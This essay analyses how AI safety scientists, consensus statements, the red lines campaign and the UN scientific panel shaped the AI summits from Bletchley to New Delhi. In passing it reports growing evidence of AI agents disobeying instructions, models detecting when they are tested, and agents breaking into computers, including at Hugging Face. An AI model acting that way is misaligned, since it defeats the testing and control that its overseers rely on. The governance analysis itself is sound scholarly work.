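The aviation comparison somewhat overstates AI developers' incentive to cooperate. Regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, which gives both manufacturers a reason to cooperate, but few AI developers face anything similar. Safety research can also be worth a lot of money. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it helped make language models into commercial products. The argument works best for information with no commercial value, such as accident reports. By October 2026 the United States and China had made a narrow deal on AI incidents, as described in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Singapore group expected rivals to accept this kind of cooperation, although nothing shows that the group brought the deal about.

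### Singapore's interest, and the second meeting

Like France and India, Singapore had its own priorities as host, but they suited the scientists. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, the digital minister, Teo (2026), said that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete on trust instead, so she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Two officials from Singapore's media and technology regulator had described the research list as a "living document" in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and the scientists met again on 18 and 19 May 2026 to update it.

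This time Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei all had staff among the contributors, who came from 13 countries. The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth area of research, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

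The scientists also added a note sorting their research priorities by subjects that officials deal with, such as child safety and cyberattacks. They acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods would achieve little unless developers had stronger incentives to use them. This weakens the case for a purely technical meeting, because a longer list of research problems does not address the main obstacle if companies are not using the methods they already have. Teo mentioned offers of funding for the research but gave no amounts.

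### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines covered what Singapore had left out. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa addressed the General Assembly about red lines, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*.

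More than 200 prominent people had signed by the launch, and the total later passed 300, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, among them Hinton, Bengio, Yao and the chemist Jennifer Doudna. Former Irish president Mary Robinson also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign as companies, but the Chinese developer Z.ai did.

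The campaign deliberately left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. It offered only examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on AI that copies itself without permission, and on AI that nobody can switch off. This vagueness helped to attract signatories who might disagree over details, but it also makes the examples hard to apply. One would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. In 2026 Z.ai published a model with strong hacking skills for anyone to download, and it is unclear whether this would cross the line because nobody has defined it.

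The organisers did publish a detailed route to an agreement:

| Planned step | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 | The declaration has none |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | The panel published a brief on the risks of AI agents |
| The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 produces a document summarising agreed red lines | The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of red lines, but governments agreed none |
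| A General Assembly resolution or a group of ministers opens the way to treaty negotiations by the end of 2026 | No sign of either |

Two months after the Dialogue, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Donald Trump then dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). In late November Guterres gave governments a new deadline, asking them to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). The campaign has almost certainly missed its own deadline.

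Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) had predicted this in the week of the launch. It compared such appeals to "experts screaming into the void", because neither the United States nor China seemed likely to slow down. The organisers can cite some progress, having held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoken to diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children, though most people who attend a workshop on red lines already want them. The organisers also name Vice-President Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

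Their best precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. A country that joined could destroy its own landmines whatever the others did. But most governments have no frontier AI to give up, because American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of it. A treaty without the United States and China could still restrict which AI systems companies may sell in member countries, but it could not stop American and Chinese companies from building them.

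The UN route was also a poor fit for the campaign's military red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control. A July 2025 draft by the UN General Assembly (2025) limited both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Guterres told the Dialogue that it was about civilian AI, but then called for a ban on "killer robots". Governments would have had to negotiate the military red lines somewhere else.

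### A scientific panel with a permanent mandate

The idea for the UN panel came from Guterres's expert advisers, who proposed a body modelled on the climate panel, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Member states established the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

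The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. The UN General Assembly requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines.

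Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the General Assembly appointed the members. Inquirer quotes an American delegate who complained about "the nontransparent way" of choosing them and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Two Americans still sit on the panel. A practical advantage of personal membership is that the United States cannot withdraw a scientist who does not represent it. It lost its seat on the advisory panel for Bengio's other report when it stopped supporting that report.

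The members had less than five months to write their first report. On 19 June 2026, shortly before publication, the co-chairs described the work to the General Assembly. An automatic transcript is in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members had formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to human rights, and met in Madrid in April. Most then attended two or three online meetings a week. No member could veto a finding that most members supported. Before publication, each could approve the text or have an objection printed at the end, and nobody objected.

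Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should therefore read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Governments wanted different things from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for concrete recommendations on how poorer countries could get access to AI. India wanted the panel to give equal attention to AI's benefits and to avoid prescribing policy. The European Union asked how the panel would handle members' ties to technology companies. Ressa answered that members disclose conflicts of interest continually and that access to drafts is strictly limited. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel makes no recommendations, because it would quickly become politicised if it did.

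### The panel in Geneva

The preliminary report came out in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had created in the same resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also warned that nothing in science guarantees that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that evidence of disobedience was growing.

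Nearly 4,000 people joined the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs were scheduled to present the report on the first morning. Guterres based much of his opening speech on the report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He took three warnings from the science: AI was advancing too fast for existing institutions, a few companies and countries held too much power over it, and people were losing the ability to tell truth from lies. At the report's launch, he had told governments "do not wait", UN News reported.

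The Dialogue gave a scientific assessment a more prominent place than any summit since Seoul had, but it had less power than a summit to act on that assessment. One of its co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, said the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". Guterres asked for common safety standards for frontier systems and proposed a pledge under which companies would test any AI that children can use, but governments did not have to accept either request.

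The panel worked faster than an annual report would suggest. In September it published its brief on AI agents, which included an account of the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The brief was available by then, but it is not known whether any minister used it.

### Do the two reports duplicate each other?

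| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | Governments at Bletchley | The General Assembly |
| Subject | Emerging risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who writes it | Experts whom the chair appoints | The 40 members |
| Who decides | The chair | The members, by broad agreement |
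| Role of governments | 29 of them nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | All of them can vote on the membership and question the co-chairs |
| Reserved audience | None since Seoul | The General Assembly and the Global Dialogue |

The UN panel writes more independently of governments, since no government nominee reviews its draft. But it is otherwise more constrained, because it must satisfy 40 members from 37 countries and keep to a mandate that states negotiated line by line. Bengio can overrule his advisers on the safety report, but he has one vote among 40 on the UN panel.

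Both reports describe AI agents that work with little supervision, models that can detect when they are being tested, and the danger that evidence will arrive too late for governments to act on it. An official who has read one report will learn little from the other on these subjects. But the UN report also covers farming, education, culture and human rights, which the safety report leaves out. The safety report is more useful to a government that has to decide how to test a frontier model, while the UN report is more useful to one that mainly buys AI from abroad.

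The overlap in who produced these documents is a bigger concern. Bengio leads both reports, helped to plan both Singapore meetings and signed the red lines call. Ressa also signed it, so both leaders of the UN panel, which makes no recommendations, have publicly recommended a treaty. Sören Mindermann is scientific lead of the safety report and was a lead writer of the second Singapore text, which draws on that report. A minister who finds the same warning in three documents may treat it as three independent confirmations when it is closer to one. The UN panel helps to correct this because most of its members come from outside this group.

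### Leaving the summits or staying

Ressa gave the General Assembly the best case for leaving the summits. She said the panel is a body with a mandate and a timetable, "not a summit" and "not a communiqué". The safety report's place on the programme in Paris and New Delhi depended on whether the host liked the subject, but the panel's next report does not depend on the next host. The UN is also open to every country, while only a small group of mostly rich countries attended the early summits.

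Tegmark told AFP that "the easiest way to get the political will is to do the nerd research", an argument that did not depend on the UN. Scientists had worked out that a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet, and this helped persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to restrain their arsenals without anyone having to live through such a war. But this history also supports staying with the AI summits, since Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated face to face at a series of summits, and the research mattered because it had reached them before they met.

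Scientists who leave the AI summits for the UN also face more American opposition. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but objected to the UN panel. At the Security Council, US science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The UN's interest in AI may depend partly on its secretary-general. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical.

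Summit hosts can also change position. France kept loss of control off the agenda at its Paris summit but brought the subject to the UN Security Council nineteen months later, after AI agents had broken into real computers. A scientist who had stopped talking to French officials in 2025 would have missed the change.

In practice, hardly anyone has left the summits. Singapore shared its plans for the second scientific meeting at the New Delhi summit, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from its digital ministry, MDDI. The red lines campaign held a workshop there, and AI Safety Connect ran Russell's session. These groups use the summits to meet officials and do their slower work elsewhere.

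The UN panel's first annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*. The Geneva summit opens about a month later, so the ministers attending should have a new assessment that their own governments asked for, whether or not the Swiss put it on the programme.

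## What the cases have in common: timing, access and the host's aims

The nine cases range from an unsolicited paper to reports sponsored by thirty governments. The table shows the number of days between each publication or event and the opening of the nearest summit.

| Case | Date | Days before the summit | Who commissioned it | Main demand | Clearest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus paper on extreme risks | 24 October 2023; *Science* version 20 May 2024 | 8 (Bletchley); 1 (Seoul) | Nobody | Binding rules, and a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Commitments: if-then promises in Seoul, though the idea was older |
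| Ditchley Park statement | 31 October 2023 | 1 (Bletchley) | Nobody | Registration, audits and shutdown at red lines | None established |
| Openness statement; academies' response | Late October 2023; after the summit | A few (Bletchley); none | Nobody | Investment in open AI; attention to present harms | Institutions: ROOST, launched in Paris |
| Interim scientific report | 17 May 2024 | 4 (Seoul) | Britain, with the Bletchley countries | None allowed | Agenda and text: a ministers' session and two mentions |
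| First full safety report | 29 January 2025 | 12 (Paris) | The same governments | None allowed | Agenda: an hour at the science conference |
| Safety and ethics conference | 6–7 February 2025 | 4 (Paris) | The researchers' association | Binding safety standards | None established |
| Science Days | 6–7 February 2025 | 4 (Paris) | The French government | None | Agenda: official status |
| Second safety report | 3 February 2026 | 13 (New Delhi) | The same governments, without the United States | None allowed | Agenda: an hour at the summit |
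| Singapore Consensus, red lines call and UN panel | May 2025; September 2025; appointed February 2026 | 284; about 150; not timed to a summit | Researchers; campaigners; the General Assembly | Shared research; red lines by the end of 2026; none | Institutions: the UN panel itself |

Only the interim report appeared in both a summit's main programme and its texts. The two later editions had the same chair and more contributors, but governments left them out of the summit declarations. Any explanation of scientists' influence has to account for this difference.

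### Were the scientists too late?

Most of the statements and conferences came too late to change a summit text, if that was the aim. But comparing their timing with the drafting shows that lateness explains less than it seems to.

| Summit | What is known of the drafting | When the scientists published |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Draft dated 16 October 2023; final wording due on 25 October | Consensus paper 8 days after the draft; Ditchley statement 15 days after |
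| Seoul | EU delegations discussed drafts on 8 May 2024; final versions on 13 May | Interim report 4 days after the final versions; *Science* paper 7 days after; its October preprint more than six months before the drafts |
| Paris | Draft dated 30 January 2025; EU approval complete on 6 February | Full report 1 day before the draft; the association's call to action 8 days after |
| New Delhi | Revised draft circulated on 10 February 2026 | Second report 7 days before the draft; its two updates in October and November 2025 |

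In a little over two years, the scientists went from publishing eight days after a draft to publishing a week before one, and governments took less notice of them. If lateness had been the main obstacle, governments should have taken more notice of the reports for Paris and New Delhi than of the interim report, which came out when the Seoul texts were already final. Negotiators could mention the interim report before its publication because their own governments had ordered it for that summit, and being expected helped it more than being early helped the later reports.

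The work also began before the drafting dates. According to the UK government's introduction to the summit (2023), Britain's two summit representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and leading AI developers in early September. Milligan and Deutsch reported that by mid-October the draft already included a request for "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" from developers on their plans to monitor dangerous capabilities. Officials also had their own summary of the evidence, a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI that the UK government published on 25 October, the day after the consensus paper.

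The consensus paper's October preprint, unlike the *Science* version, came out early enough to have influenced the Seoul pledges. The date doesn't prove that it did, and Anthropic's if-then policy, another possible influence, was even older.

The best time to influence the Bletchley summit was probably the spring of 2023, before Britain had decided what it wanted from it. In March, the government said in a white paper that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind chatbots. It then announced £100 million for a taskforce to secure British capabilities and help people adopt AI. By the end of June, Rishi Sunak had announced a safety summit and refocused the taskforce on safety.

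The two open letters on AI risk appeared during these months, when companies were also lobbying. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a meeting in May at which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. All three also signed the extinction statement that month. A House of Lords committee had already suggested in 2018 that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI. Scientists helped to change the government's mind that spring, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the company heads who were giving the same warning.

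### Scientists inside the process

Yoshua Bengio was already advising the British government when he published the consensus paper. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report from 7 September, lists him and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center among the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board. The board also included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and, as vice-chair, Clifford, who was planning the summit. David Krueger, who co-wrote the consensus paper, was helping the taskforce plan its research before Bletchley.

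These posts connect two of the clearest results to people who could have suggested them in private. Anthropic credited Christiano's organisation with the idea behind the companies' Seoul promises, and Christiano was on a board with the Bletchley summit's planner eight weeks before that summit. Bengio was on the same board while officials were drafting their proposal for a scientific report, which he later chaired. The progress report does not record what either man advised, so the posts show only that they had the opportunity to suggest these results.

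Officials also gave their own account of where the idea for the report came from, or at least who supported it. Before Bletchley, they held or planned 24 events with academics, businesses and charities, and ministers attended most of them. In a summary dated 31 October, the UK government wrote that there would be "significant benefit in a synthesised assessment" of the evidence and that Britain was well placed to lead it. But officials had proposed such a report to other governments two weeks earlier. The participants may have inspired the proposal, or officials may have picked out comments that supported a decision they had already made.

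Attendance lists show how quickly academics lost ground to companies:

- For Bletchley, the UK government listed 46 academic and civil society bodies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies on the same list, half of them based in the United States.
- For Seoul, the UK government listed nine academic and civil society bodies and 18 from industry. Only four of the nine were universities or research institutes.

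Company heads also got into the more important session, where they could speak directly to government leaders. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* announced that "a select number of global industry leaders" would join the heads of government in Seoul for their online session, but did not mention scientists. According to the UK government's programme, academics had a place in the ministers' session the next day, which covered the interim report, the scientists' own subject.

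The lists are only a rough guide. They count organisations instead of people, so a university that sent one professor counts as much as a company that sent its chief executive and five advisers. The Seoul list is also incomplete. It names 20 governments, although 27 countries signed the ministers' statement, and it leaves out Zhipu, which signed the companies' commitments. The published totals for Paris and New Delhi do not separate academics from company staff, so they cannot be used to compare the two groups.

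Scientists had many opportunities to speak in Paris, but they could talk about loss of control all week without meeting anyone who was still negotiating. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes about 100 side events over some ten days and calls Bengio "omnipresent" at them. But researchers and civil society groups seemed to be holding "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

The people with influence over the summit had also changed. Anne Bouverot, now the summit's organiser, and Jean-Noël Barrot, now foreign minister, had both signed the openness statement. Bengio's team also had access to the French government through Guillaume Avrin, who sat on the report's advisory panel, but that was not enough. Access seems to work when the host already wants what the adviser is offering. Its effect is hard to test separately from the host's aims, because hosts choose their advisers.

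Access can last longer than a summit when scientists take public posts. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning researcher who joined the British taskforce in 2023, became a research director of the AI Safety Institute, and Bengio stayed on its advisory board. People also moved from government to universities. According to his Oxford Martin School profile, Henry de Zoete advised the prime minister, led Britain's work on Bletchley and was one of its two chief negotiators for Seoul. He left government in July 2024 and became a visiting fellow at Oxford.

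### The same scientists under different hosts

De Zoete and Bengio then helped write the most detailed study of the series, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). It found that each summit's focus had "largely followed the host country's national priorities". The host had usually decided whom to invite as well. The authors knew the process from the inside, but several had reasons to defend it, and two were from Google DeepMind. The authors finished the study before the Paris summit, so they were not reacting to its result.

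Bengio's report is the best test of this finding, because its chair and main subject hardly changed while the hosts did. Its place on the programme shrank from a ministers' session in Seoul to a one-hour session apart from the leaders in Paris and New Delhi. The report's conclusions became more worrying over this period, so weak evidence cannot explain the decline.

Even Britain, the host most interested in extreme risks, took only part of what scientists offered. Sunak wanted tests and a review of the evidence, but said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The consensus paper's demands for licensing and liability therefore had little chance at Bletchley, whenever it was published. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

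Labour also asked Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit, to write a national plan for AI's opportunities. He knew the same risks as before, but he wrote a very different document for a government with different aims. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a significant contribution to AI safety and argues that its policy has since shifted, "with major global implications". A host's interest can therefore fade at home as well as when the summit moves to another country.

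South Korea is a less clear test because Britain co-hosted its summit. The Korean government did promote its own industry in the ministers' statement, which includes its plans for low-power AI chips, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. But the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also favoured a broader summit. She said at an event held by the trade body techUK that Seoul would widen the focus from mainly safety to safety, innovation and inclusion. Bengio's report stayed on this broader programme, so a wide agenda does not have to exclude a scientific assessment.

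France showed its preference in the hall, where banners promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI. It still listened to experts on subjects it already cared about, such as energy. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Transformer that the summit's observatory for AI's energy use matched recommendations his organisation had received in an earlier consultation. Nobody achieved anything similar with risk thresholds, although governments had promised in Seoul to work on them.

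*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for new institutions, had called the summits a "natural venue" for agreeing those thresholds. It also noted that France was emphasising access to AI and sharing its benefits, and this observation predicted the Paris text better than the first.

Companies made much more progress on their safety frameworks than ministers did on thresholds, although both had the same deadline. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published their frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and the blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, expected such frameworks to be the summits' main concrete legacy. CSIS found that many signatories had kept their promise, but that none presented its framework at the summit. Companies could publish without France's help, while ministers needed a host to arrange the talks on thresholds. Scientists'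 projects have also lasted longest when they did not need the next host's consent. The safety report, for example, survived because its secretariat was in London.

### Could the summits depend less on their hosts?

Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. A core group of countries would set the agenda for the first, on governing advanced AI, and the host would set the agenda for the second, on AI in the public interest. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, a small permanent team would track promises, and technical meetings between summits would check progress. Under this system, France could have held its sessions on jobs and culture without dropping the work on thresholds.

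The proposal has a drawback, which the study acknowledges. Leaders give a summit their time and prestige partly because they can shape it, so a host with less freedom may care less about the result. The proposal also depends on the core group continuing to want to discuss extreme risks. The United States would have been a member, and a committee that included Vice-President Vance might have removed the subject more thoroughly than France did.

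The study suggested a core group of 16 members, including China and the EU. Only countries in the group could bid to host, which would have excluded Switzerland. Yet the study also recommended neutral venues so that rival AI powers would attend, which makes Geneva an obvious choice.

### Did disagreement let hosts choose their experts?

By 2025 any host could find a famous scientist who shared its view. Britain could quote Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on the risk of extinction, and France could invite Yann LeCun and Michael Jordan to argue publicly against early regulation. The rival statements of October 2023 had made these disagreements public and given officials lists of people on each side.

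Britain invited a wider range of groups to Bletchley than it recruited for its taskforce. The invitation list included the Mozilla Foundation, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which were more concerned with corporate power and present harms. Most of the taskforce's first research partners, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center's testing team, worked on severe risks. An exception was the Collective Intelligence Project, which sent its two founders to develop tests of AI's effects on society. France also invited both sides, though it gave Bengio an hour at a conference that Jordan chaired.

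The order of events suggests that hosts settled their aims before they found suitable experts. Britain published its objectives for Bletchley in early September 2023, seven weeks before the first of the rival statements, and France had chosen its broader agenda long before the Science Days. Disagreement among scientists made these choices easier to defend, but there is no sign that it caused them.

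A united scientific community might not have done much better. Bengio's report had brought the two sides together, but France and India still left it out of their declarations. The Singapore Consensus also had no visible effect on the New Delhi declaration, although it came out nine months before the summit.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that although Bengio's team summarises evidence, no established body helps the whole field work out a common position on policy. He thinks the summits cannot do this because they are too political and do not put researchers first. As an example, he compares the speeches of two American vice-presidents. At Bletchley, Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while JD Vance went to Paris to talk about opportunity.

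Bommasani proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. It would borrow methods from the climate panel, whose authors discuss a question until they reach reasoned agreement. If they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. This would fix a weakness of the interim report, in which "some experts" could mean almost any number. Bommasani also warns that several competing efforts to form a consensus would divide the field further, which is roughly what happened before Bletchley.

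NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani admits this but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage it. A host would also be as free to ignore NeurIPS as it was to ignore Bengio. The proposal would make scientific advice clearer and harder to misrepresent, but it would not give scientists a place on the agenda.

### Rivalry, elections and the size of the summits

More than the hosts' aims changed between Bletchley and New Delhi. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China, Kalish attributes the movement's lack of lasting influence to competition between the two powers. Kalish treats the scientists as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose shared knowledge gives them a claim to advise governments. Kalish argues that the network had many of the right features, but that governments would not act on its advice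 because they feared falling behind.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains the failure to agree on binding limits better than it explains the changes from one summit to the next. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, both countries endorsed a declaration at Bletchley that warned of catastrophic harm. Throughout the series of summits, rivalry limited what governments would promise, so it cannot by itself explain why they discussed extreme risks in 2023 and avoided them in 2025.

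The effect of the American election is harder to separate from that of the hosts' aims. Joe Biden was president during the two summits that made room for Bengio's report, and Donald Trump during the two that left it out of their texts. In Paris, the host's aims were more likely the main cause, because France had chosen its broader agenda months before the vote. There is no such evidence for New Delhi. India wanted a summit about development, and the United States had just withdrawn its support from the report. Either would have been reason enough to leave it out.

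The number of countries may also have mattered. CSIS notes that inviting more than 100 countries to Paris made consensus much more difficult, although it helped France attract investment. A larger group tends to produce a vaguer text, and the most specific description of AI's dangers came from the 27 countries and the EU that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. But the size of the group is a weak explanation for not mentioning Bengio's report in Paris, since most of the report's sponsors were among the signatories.

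Successive drafts showing which government asked for each change would settle much of this. The Bletchley and Paris drafts that journalists obtained show what officials had written by a certain date, but not who had suggested it. The New Delhi draft of 10 February was already a revision and nearly identical to the final text, so any argument over safety would have come earlier. People who organised the previous summits could fill some of these gaps. Several of them attended a workshop for the study by Velasco and colleagues, but the workshop was held to plan future summits, and the study does not report which scientists the organisers had listened to.
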